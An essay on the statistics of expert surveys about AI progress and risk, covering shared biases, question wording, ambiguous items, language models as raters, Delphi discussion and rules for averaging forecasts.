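Experts on AI read many of the same papers and benchmark results, so a flaw in a prominent result can affect them all. Researchers can introduce the same kind of flaw by giving every respondent the same background information. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and told respondents that the latest figure was 2%. That figure came from an early version of a paper, and a later version estimated 1.6% to 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of 4.1%.

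The median expert forecast 18%, nine times the baseline shown on the screen. Someone who expected ninefold growth from a baseline of 4.1% would have answered 37%. Nobody knows how many experts reasoned this way, and some probably knew other estimates. But any error the baseline caused would push most answers in the same direction, and it would not be visible in their spread.

Background information is still useful, because without it each expert would start from a different guess about the present. Researchers could split the panel randomly in half and show each half a different plausible baseline. The difference between the two halves' estimates would measure how much the baseline affects them.

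Experts' knowledge also goes out of date at the same time. Respondents to the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues answered before ChatGPT came out. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, fourteen months later, that date was 2047. It had moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey. If the 2023 forecast was better informed, much of the 13-year difference was an error that the 2022 respondents shared, and surveying more experts in 2022 would only have estimated the outdated opinion more precisely.

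### Who accepts the invitation

If the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, the difference acts like a shared error, because inviting more people in the same way recruits more of the same kind of respondent. Murphy and colleagues report that 280 of the 4,013 potential experts on their full list completed at least one survey. The response rate was 7% overall, but 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry.

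Twenty-eight percent of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. The definition of ties was broad and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. So the panel could have been too worried about AI, too unfamiliar with the newest systems, or both.

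The researchers adjusted for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives more weight to under-represented kinds of respondents until the weighted panel resembles the people invited in age, experience, education, affiliation and several other characteristics. This adjustment barely changed the main results.

Raking may barely change the average even when groups disagree substantially, so a small change is only limited reassurance. Suppose that people with ties to Effective Altruism gave an item a probability 0.20 higher than everyone else did. Cutting their share from 28% to 14% would lower the average by 0.14 × 0.20, or about 0.03. Raking also assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. It can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as willingness to spend time on monthly AI forecasting surveys, each of which took the experts a median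 of 44 minutes.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on the panel gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences. This makes it less likely that the mix of professions distorted the average. But the four groups follow much of the same public discussion, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the average is accurate than it would be if they had relied on separate evidence.

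### How the researchers word the question

Question wording is the easiest source of shared error to test, because researchers can give different versions to randomly chosen groups. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some respondents to estimate when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others to estimate the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

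The forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between the answers for tasks and for occupations is still useful as a measure of how much wording can change a forecast. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that could do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. The researchers also found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and don't know the cause. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after several others about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about hard cases may have made people more cautious. Some may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said to consider only feasibility.

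The sampling error was small compared with this effect. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, AI Impacts reports a mean probability that machines would reach the milestone within 20 years of 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations, a gap of 22 points. About 860 people answered the tasks version and 390 the occupations version. Even if the individual answers were as spread out as these averages allow, the 95% interval for the gap would extend less than 5 points either way. If both versions ask about the same event, at least one of the averages must be 11 points or more from the correct probability, more than twice that margin.

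The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, while the others gave years for fixed probabilities. For tasks, a 50% chance was 34 years away according to the first group and 17 according to the second. The researchers weighted the two equally because they didn't know which was more accurate. That is a sensible compromise, but the error of the average depends on how far these two wordings can differ from the others that could have been used.

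Wording can even lead people to give a higher average probability to an event than to a broader event that includes it. In the same survey, 1,321 people gave an average probability of 16.2% that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another 661 people gave an average of 19.4% for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference is 3.2 points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points based on the reported standard deviations, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

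Publishing results for several wordings helps only if readers see them. AI Impacts looked at 20 papers that cited the survey, and seven of them gave a date for human-level performance. Six of those reported only the result for tasks, and one also reported the later date for occupations.

### A disputed question about scenarios

One question in the first survey of the panel run by Murphy and colleagues caused a dispute. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the researchers at first reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

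Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote doesn't imply a 55% chance of winning. The critique by titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far the two can differ. In an example adapted from that post, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then

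0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The survey's scoring rule penalised squared errors, so this expert's best answer would be 36%. If the rule had penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The published average could therefore reflect different opinions, depending on how respondents understood the question and how much they trusted the future panel.

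At least one experienced forecaster admitted misreading the question, according to titotal. Respondents had to read three and a half pages of text. The researchers have since corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

They also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. They added that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so a problem with this question has little effect on the results. Both points are fair, but the survey still lost information about what respondents believed. The simplest remedy, which titotal proposes, is to ask directly for the probability of rapid progress and add a separate question that researchers can score.

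Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI did about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots loaded dishwashers. Because the scenarios included no option for near-stagnation, they could have shifted everyone's answers towards faster progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the wording "best matching" also covered slower progress and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

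The software part of the objection is weaker now, since METR measured 80% success on tasks of about three hours as early as May 2026. Whether the list of options influenced the answers is a separate issue, and Bouchard is right that one version of the question can't settle it. That would require giving a random half of the panel a second version with a lower scenario.

In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This question is clearer because researchers can check whether the event happens, but the answer still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

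### Language models as extra raters

In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had one language model score 18,796 work tasks in six hours for about $5. If models' errors were independent, researchers could cheaply get a nearly perfect estimate by averaging many models' ratings. The value of these raters therefore depends mainly on how many errors they share with one another and with experts.

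The most detailed evidence comes from *Nine Raters, One Index*. Nine models from three companies rated 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs. A single model's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, and the average of all nine reached 0.96, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

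Despite this, the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. This is possible because the reliability figure measures consistency, which ignores differences in how high or low each model scores overall. The models ordered the activities similarly but placed them at different levels, with average job scores from 0.29 to 0.46. All of these averages are below 0.5, so a modest change in level moves many jobs across that threshold. The nine-model average is therefore a poor way to count the highly exposed jobs, although it is a good way to find out which jobs the models consider more exposed to AI.

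The paper divides each rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + error common to all models + the model's own systematic error + remainder.

Averaging over models reduces the last two parts but not the common error. Comparing the models can't reveal the common error either, because it enters every rating in the same way as the true exposure. The models could easily share an error, since their training data probably include much of the same writing about which jobs AI will affect. If they do, the 0.96 partly measures how consistently the models repeat that writing.

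The researchers checked their index against outside evidence. It predicted moderately well which workers reported using AI, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But workers may have absorbed the same public discussion as the raters, and may be quicker to label a tool "AI" if it helps with a task that people associate with AI. The researchers therefore also examined pay and job advertisements, which don't depend on workers' perceptions, but they acknowledged that none of these tests could rule out a shared error.

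They also repeated each analysis separately with each model's ratings. With all nine sets of ratings, pay in more exposed occupations fell from 2022 relative to pay in less exposed ones, although that trend had begun earlier. For new job advertisements, after they adjusted for remote work, the association with exposure was clearly positive with seven models' ratings and slightly negative with the other two. Any study that uses model ratings should report this range, because it shows which conclusions depend on the choice of model. Even when all nine models agree, they may share the same error.

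Models from the same company may share further errors. Espinal Maya found a correlation of 0.77 between the scores of two Claude models on 114 tasks, but only 0.41 and 0.31 between those models and one from OpenAI. The OpenAI model may have been noisier, or the Claude models may have shared errors. The paper estimates the noise in its scores from the differences between the two Claude models, assuming that their errors are independent, and recommends using models from one family because they agree more closely. That seems like the wrong choice, because any error the two models share cancels in the difference and makes the scores look more accurate than they are.

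Repeated runs of one model add even less. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, a second run of Gemini 1.5 Pro put the activities in nearly the same order as the first, with a reliability of 0.96 for a single run. Averaging many runs removes the little randomness there is but keeps all of the model's systematic errors. If a study added 300 such runs to the ratings of 36 experts and weighted them all equally, that one model would have almost 90% of the weight in the average.

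Models can still supplement experts if the two groups make different mistakes. In the running example with a shared error of 0.10, the average of 36 experts has a total error of 0.112. Suppose the average of several models has an error of 0.15. If the two errors are unrelated, the midpoint between the averages has an error of 0.094, which is lower than any number of additional experts of the same kind could achieve. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the midpoint's error is 0.114, slightly worse than that of the experts alone. The errors could well be correlated like this if the models learned about AI from the experts' own papers.

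Model ratings also can't replace expert ratings in a study of expert opinion, because a model isn't a member of the population being studied. They are more useful for extending a study to thousands of tasks that no panel has time to rate. Experts could rate a random sample of those tasks to show how much higher or lower the models' ratings are than their own. Direct tests of AI on some of the same tasks would be better still, because they could expose errors that experts and models share.

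## When disagreement means that experts answered different questions

Experts can also disagree because a question is vague and each of them fills in the missing details differently. One may estimate the probability for an AI system built for a single task, while another estimates it for a general system that has to handle every task on the list. Their estimates can then differ even if they hold the same views about AI, and the average isn't an estimate for either version of the question.

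### The OECD's numeracy ratings

The OECD ran into this problem when it asked computer scientists how well AI could do on its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of everyday reading and mathematics. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, 11 experts rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions in 2021. The scale ran from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it") in steps of 25 points. The OECD told the experts to assume that a research team had a year and $1 million to adapt current techniques to the test.

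The experts disagreed so much about the numeracy questions that in September 2022 the OECD asked four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate them too. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that five of the combined group of 15 gave AI an average of 0–20% across these questions, and four gave it 80–100%.

The OECD turned the ratings into votes. It counted 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no, and it left out "Maybe" and "Don't know". The experts reached a majority on 53 of the 56 numeracy questions, nearly the same proportion as in literacy. This is very weak evidence of agreement, because only a tie can prevent a majority. If every expert had tossed a coin, about 51 numeracy questions would still have had a majority.

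| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Questions with a simple majority | 54 | 53 |
| – expected from coin tosses | 52 | 51 |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
| – expected from coin tosses | 21 | 15 |
| "Maybe" and "Don't know" answers | 20% | 12% |

Two-thirds majorities are harder to get by chance. The literacy experts reached more than twice as many as coin tosses would have produced, but the numeracy experts reached only about three more. The numeracy experts weren't guessing, but their optimists and pessimists largely cancelled each other out, so the people in the middle decided many of the votes.

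The numeracy experts were also fairly sure of their answers, since they chose "Maybe" or "Don't know" less often than the literacy experts did. If they had simply lacked information about AI's mathematical abilities, they would probably have chosen those answers more often.

The group discussion revealed a better explanation. In one question, test-takers use a salesperson's logbook to work out how much the company owes her for a trip, multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts gave high ratings, arguing that developers could train a system on enough similar tables to answer it. Others accepted that but gave low ratings because they doubted that a single system could answer this question and all the others, which include graphs, maps and images. Both groups could have been right. The instructions had told everyone to imagine one system for the whole numeracy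 test, so stating the definition once wasn't enough.

The literacy questions had the same ambiguity. Some experts assumed that a system could find answers by matching words in the question to words in the text, while others thought it would have to understand the text. But even the most pessimistic literacy expert gave AI an average of 46%. The experts considered these questions closer to problems that AI researchers already worked on, and the formats varied less.

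For the second round of numeracy ratings, the OECD gave the four specialists a fuller description of the test and nine example questions. Before they gave their ratings, it also asked them to describe one system that could take the whole test. They found the exercise clear, yet one gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ratings and two were in between. The ratings differed this time because three specialists counted the progress they expected during the year of preparation, while the most pessimistic rated AI as it was. All four agreed that AI couldn't yet pass the test but soon would.

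Four specialists are too few to show whether the clearer instructions reduced the spread. The OECD found that their vote totals resembled those of the first 11 experts, and concluded that the new instructions had little effect on group ratings. But two panels can produce similar totals while answering different questions. The combined results for all 15 also mix ratings of AI at two dates about nine months apart, and researchers released several language models specialised in mathematics between those dates.

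### What an average of two camps means

In the running example, the item with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.30 could have the same problem. Suppose that 18 of the 36 experts rate a system built only for that task, with ratings clustered around 0.90, and the other 18 rate a general system, with ratings clustered around 0.34. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.11, the 36 ratings together still have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.72, but only one or two of the experts would give a rating in that range.

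| Experts | All ratings | Single-task system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
| 360 | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.02 |

With ten times as many experts, the combined average would be about three times as precise, but it would still not be an answer to either question. Each camp's average is more precise than the combined one, even though it uses only half of the ratings, because 87% of the variance comes from the gap between the camps.

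The combined average also depends on how many experts interpret the question each way. If p is the share who have a single-task system in mind, then

average = p × 0.90 + (1 − p) × 0.34.

The average is 0.53 if a third of the panel has that system in mind and 0.71 if two-thirds do. A small change in the instructions could move the average that far without anyone changing their mind about AI, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that shift.

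A reader who doesn't know which kind of system a company will build can legitimately use the formula by setting p to the probability that it will be a single-task system. If p is 0.8, the overall probability that AI can do the task is 0.79. But the share of experts who imagined a single-task system doesn't indicate how likely the company is to build one, so the reader needs the two averages separately.

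Averaging all the estimates is still more accurate than picking an expert at random, but less accurate than asking only the experts who answered the intended question. If the correct answer for the single-task system is 0.90, the combined average is off by 0.28, while the experts who answered that question are typically off by 0.11.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Experts can also have the same system in mind but differ over what counts as success. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language-model replies to invented messages about mental-health problems, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness. They had first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising, but the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was still between 0.09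 and 0.30, depending on the quality. The reliability of the three psychiatrists' average rating was only 0.22 to 0.56.

Reliability was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which measured how clear a reply was about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5 and averaged 3.8. In interviews, C explained that a reply only earned a high score if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A only required that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The two raters were answering different questions about the text, and a careful reader could answer either one.

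Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. Because C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, the 96% figure mostly reflects C's stricter standard rather than opposite views about particular replies.

The differences between the psychiatrists were consistent across the study. A's score was higher than C's in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The paper describes C as the strictest rater throughout, but this is less certain for the two scales that measure potential harm, because the paper says both that 5 is the best score on every scale and that higher scores on these two mean more harm.

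Jafari and colleagues use these results to argue against averaging. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 2 and another gives it a 4, the average of 3 reflects a standard that neither holds. Anyone who uses that number to train or approve an AI system has chosen a compromise between two clinical philosophies, perhaps without noticing. The researchers doubt that more training for the raters would help, since the psychiatrists understood the scales and disagreed about what an AI should do. Prolonged discussion might produce agreement, but only because people conformed. They also argue that a larger panel would not resolve the differences.

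Defenders of averaging might reply that an average can be useful without matching anyone's opinion. If the same three people rate all the AI systems, C's severity hardly affects how the systems compare. A larger panel would also make the average more precise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 30 similar psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.74 even for boundaries. That average would be fairly reproducible, although people could still dispute what it meant.

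The study is also too small to establish that the psychiatrists' philosophies caused the differences. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that person's scoring habits. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the researchers also can't measure how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and the missing repeat ratings, and call their result an existence proof that other panels need to replicate.

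The researchers' case against averaging is strongest for questions about values, such as how cautious an AI should be with a suicidal user, and weaker for questions about what AI can do, which have a correct answer once someone has defined the task. They could have avoided much of the problem with boundaries by asking about explicit reminders and referrals separately. Their recommendations are fairly moderate. They would keep ordinary averaging for qualities that experts rate reliably. For the rest, they would have experts describe their approach before they start and label each rating with it.

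### How to find out whether experts answered different questions

A standard deviation seldom shows whether experts are split into camps. The two-camp panel above, for example, has the same standard deviation as the original panel, 0.30. But a population of ratings between 0 and 1 with a single peak can't have a standard deviation above one-third, so a clearly larger value means that there is more than one peak.

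Otherwise, researchers have to plot the ratings, with a dot for each expert. Two peaks on one item are weak evidence that the experts interpreted the question differently, because small panels have gaps by chance and people favour round numbers. The evidence is much stronger if the same experts form the same two groups on item after item. An expert who has a more demanding system in mind will tend to rate everything lower, which the formulas treat as rater severity. Plotting each expert's average over all the items therefore helps too. In the running example, most of these averages would lie between 0.2 and 0.9 and bunch around 0.55. If they form two groups with few experts in between, the apparent severity may be a difference in interpretation.

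A plot can't show why the experts' estimates form groups. The experts may have understood the question differently, or they may know different research or belong to different schools of thought. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests that it may be best to analyse each school's judgements separately instead of combining them.

Written explanations, which the OECD requested after every question, can help identify why experts disagree. Someone who hasn't seen the ratings could sort the explanations by the kind of system each expert had in mind, and researchers could then check whether the kind of system predicts the rating. A more direct test is to ask every expert to rate each kind of system. If their ratings for each kind are close together, the experts mostly agreed all along, and if not, they disagree about AI itself.

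### Writing a better question

*This Is What We Don't Know*, a paper on risk assessment, warns that ambiguous terms can be a main source of uncertainty in expert judgement. A question about AI capabilities should at least specify the system, the date and the test of success. The logbook question might then read: "On 1 December 2026, can any one publicly available AI system, without further training, correctly answer at least 90 of 100 new questions like this from an image of the page?" Researchers who want to know whether one system could pass the entire test should ask that separately.

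A test of success also clarifies what the percentages mean. On the OECD's scale, 75% meant that an expert thought AI could probably answer the question. Without that explanation, an expert might use 75% to mean that AI answers three out of four such questions correctly.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate how likely a cyberattack would be to succeed if the attackers had a language model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The researchers defined "could solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. They also warn against breaking questions down too far. If experts estimate each small step of an attack separately, they may each picture a different method, and the combined estimate may not describe any attack that makes sense.

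### Asking in rounds

Researchers often can't tell that a question is ambiguous until experts have tried to answer it, which is a good reason to ask more than once. Delphi studies collect anonymous ratings over several rounds and give experts feedback on the group's answers. IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private ratings. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, an IDEA study about AI and national security, sought a shared understanding of technical terms but not agreement on the scores. This approach seems right for capability ratings too, because it clarifies the question without pressuring experts to change their answers.

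Rounds of discussion and revision don't fix a bad question by themselves. The OECD's first 11 experts saw their own ratings beside the group's averages, discussed them for four hours and could then revise them, but none did. The OECD did learn from the discussion what to rewrite.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk in a much larger Delphi study. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and the reasons others had given. For most questions, they rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

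One of the risks, AI welfare, concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. The written reasons showed that when experts rated who was responsible for addressing this risk, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. The severity scale also had no category for harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that experts thought it unimportant.

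Some of the other ratings may have the same problem in a less obvious form. A "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or several other kinds of harm. On average, experts gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause such an outcome within five years, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. An expert thinking of deaths would presumably give a much lower probability than one thinking of money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may have focused on different harms, but the interval doesn't measure how much this affected the average.

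If a study has collected ambiguous ratings, researchers can report the results separately for each interpretation of the question, with the number of experts and their average rating. They should group the experts by what they said they were rating, not by the ratings they gave. Splitting a panel's ratings at 0.5 produces two groups even if all the experts understood the question the same way.

When the explanations don't allow such a division, the full distribution is more informative than the average alone. Murray and colleagues combine their experts' estimates by repeatedly picking an expert at random and drawing a value from that expert's distribution, so two camps remain visible as two peaks. *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, a European review of the chemical bisphenol A, combined its experts' judgements both as an average and as a range covering all their opinions.

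Leaving out the contested items is a poor solution because it can change the result. On the hardest literacy questions, the OECD's estimate of AI's success rate was 70% for the ten questions on which a simple majority of experts agreed, and 86% for the seven on which a two-thirds majority agreed.

### Why discussion makes the interval too narrow

After experts discuss a question, their ratings are no longer independent, so the usual formula for the confidence interval doesn't apply. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the standard way of combining IDEA ratings still assumes independence.

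Suppose that the 36 experts in the running example discuss an item and each moves halfway towards the group's average. The average stays at 0.62, but the standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the calculated half-width falls from 0.10 to 0.05. But the panel still contains only 36 people's opinions, and the averages of different panels that held the same kind of discussion would vary as much as before, so the correct half-width is still 0.10. An interval of ±0.05 would contain the population's average only about two-thirds of the time.

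The error is larger if one person dominates. If everyone moves halfway towards the same randomly chosen speaker, the standard deviation again falls to 0.15 and the formula gives a standard error of 0.025. The true standard error is 0.156, about six times as large, because the average now depends heavily on who spoke. Anonymous ratings reduce this risk, but feedback about the group's average can still pull people towards it.

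Discussion can make the average more accurate, for example if one expert knows of a result the others missed. But a smaller spread of estimates after discussion isn't evidence that this happened. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the interval from the private first-round ratings and reporting it with the first-round average. To measure the precision of an average after discussion, they need several panels that discuss the item separately. If the 36 experts formed four groups of nine, the four group averages would be independent, and researchers could calculate an interval from them. If each expert moved halfway towards their own group's average, the interval's half-width would typically be about 0.16. That is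 three times the half-width from the usual formula, mainly because the calculation now treats the ratings as four independent results instead of 36.

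## Which averaging rule to use

Even if experts all understand the question the same way and answer privately, researchers still have to choose a rule for combining their ratings. If the aim is to report what experts think, the plain mean is usually the best choice. The other rules are mainly meant to make the combined estimate more accurate, and the more sophisticated ones need data on the experts' track records, which studies of AI seldom have.

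Suppose five experts rate a task at 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, while five others rate it at 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.40.

| Rule | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Log-odds average | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Log-odds average, extremised by 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

To compute the log-odds average, the analyst converts each rating to log-odds, averages them and converts the result back to a probability. The first panel's log-odds are −3.89, −2.20, −0.85, 0.41 and 2.94, and their average of −0.72 corresponds to a probability of 0.33. Extremising moves an average further from one half. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 gives −1.08, or a probability of 0.25.

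The first four rules give averages that differ by only 0.01 for the panel that nearly agrees, but by 0.09 for the panel that disagrees. Researchers who choose a rule after seeing widely scattered ratings can therefore influence the result, so they should choose it beforehand.

### What each rule assumes

The mean is the right probability for someone who believes that one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. It is also a good estimate if each expert's rating is the correct probability plus a random error that averages zero. The median is a good estimate if experts are only as likely to be too high as too low. Trimming makes sense if the most extreme ratings are mostly mistakes, such as ratings from someone who read the scale backwards.

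Averaging log-odds relies on the assumption that errors balance on the log-odds scale, where the step from 0.10 down to 0.01 is about six times as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.60. It therefore gives extreme ratings a lot of weight. AI Impacts compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The mean is about 5% for both pairs, but the log-odds average falls from 3.2% for the first pair to 1.0% for the second. This helps if the expert who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure, but hurts if the expert just meant "very unlikely".

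The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much the averaging rule can matter. The mean probability given for machines doing every occupation within 20 years was 12.3%, but the median was 2%, because a minority gave high probabilities that raised the mean. Answers about machines doing every task were less lopsided, with a mean of 34.7% and a median of 30%. AI Impacts preferred the median for its summary, but had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

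The log-odds could be averaged only after forecasts close to 0 or 1 were replaced with less extreme ones. The result roughly matched the mean when forecasts below 10% were raised to 10% and those above 90% were lowered to 90%. So for these data, using the mean was much like refusing to believe any forecast outside that range.

The case for the median is stronger when experts estimate dates rather than probabilities, because years have no upper limit. When respondents were asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, their median answer was 70 years and their mean was 784,000. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecast for a single system that could do 99% of human tasks was 50 years and the mean was 106. A single absurd answer can raise a mean of years without limit, but it can move a mean of 36 probabilities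 by at most 1/36, or about 0.03.

### How precise each rule is

The median is often less precise than the mean. Its standard error is roughly 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of experts and f is the density of ratings around the median. If 10% of the ratings fall within a band 0.05 wide around the median, f is 0.10/0.05 = 2.

For ratings that follow a normal curve, the median's standard error is 25% larger than the mean's, so matching the mean's precision with the median takes 57% more raters. For ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes three times as many. The median of 36 such ratings has a standard error of 0.083, compared with 0.048 for the mean.

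The median is more precise than the mean when most experts nearly agree and a few give very different ratings. Suppose that 90% of experts give ratings around 0.90 and the other 10% around 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. With 36 raters, the standard error is about 0.012 for the median and 0.036 for the mean. The two also estimate different quantities, since the population's median is 0.89 and its mean is 0.83.

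The median is least precise when the experts split into two equal camps, because hardly any ratings lie near the middle. In the panel of 36, with one camp around 0.90 and the other around 0.34, the median is about 0.76 if chance puts 20 experts in the high camp and about 0.48 if it puts 16 there. The mean only moves from 0.65 to 0.59.

A few ratings near 0 or 1 can dominate a log-odds average. If the most optimistic of the first five experts had answered 0.999 instead of 0.95, the mean would have risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the log-odds average from 0.33 to 0.52, and the extremised version from 0.25 to 0.53. This sensitivity is a serious weakness because few people can tell a 95% chance from a 99.9% chance when judging an AI system.

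Each averaging rule needs its own interval because each estimates a different feature of expert opinion. If 1,000 raters gave the first panel's five answers in equal numbers, the 95% interval would run from 0.37 to 0.42 for the mean and from 0.30 to 0.36 for the log-odds average. Both intervals are correct even though they don't overlap, so it would be a mistake to put the mean's interval around another average.

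For a trimmed mean, applying the usual standard error formula to the remaining ratings makes the interval too narrow, because dropping the extremes reduces the spread. The standard correction replaces each dropped rating with the nearest one kept, calculates the standard error from all of them, and divides it by the share of ratings kept. A bootstrap that applies the chosen rule to each resampled panel also works for means, trimmed means and log-odds averages, unless the panel is tiny. With five raters as divided as the first panel, sampling error matters more than the choice of rule, since the t interval for the mean runs from −0.08 to 0.87.

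### Why averages can be too close to one half

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why it can help to extremise an average. Their formula turns an average p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies its log-odds by a. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and larger factors push the average towards 0 or 1.

Their first reason is that the scale ends at 0 and 1. If the best estimate for a task is 0.99, an expert can be too high by at most 0.01 but too low by almost 1, so random errors pull the mean down. They don't pull the median down in the same way, because it doesn't depend on how far off the low ratings are.

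The second reason affects both. Experts who know only part of the evidence sensibly give moderate estimates, and the average stays moderate even if the group as a whole has much more evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) and *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees it land heads once should put the chance of heads next time at 2/3. If two experts have each seen a different flip land heads, both say 2/3, but together they have seen two heads, so the chance should be 3/4. If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is still right.

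With 36 experts the difference is much larger. If each has seen a separate flip land heads, the chance is 37/38, or 0.97. But all 36 experts say 0.67 whether they saw the same flip or separate ones, so the standard error is zero in both cases, and their ratings don't show whether the best estimate is 0.67 or 0.97.

Guessing wrong about this can greatly increase the error. If all 36 experts saw the same flip and the analyst extremises to 0.97, the expected squared error rises from 0.22 to 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the experts and answering 0.50.

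### How well extremising works

Baron and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 2,000 people's forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, they found the factor that gave the best (lowest) Brier score, a measure based on squared errors. They did this separately for people who rated their own expertise on the question as high and those who rated it as low.

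| Self-rated expertise | Rule | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The mean has to be extremised more than the median, and estimates from people who think they know less have to be extremised more than estimates from people who think they know more. The median is better than the mean until both are extremised, after which the mean is better.

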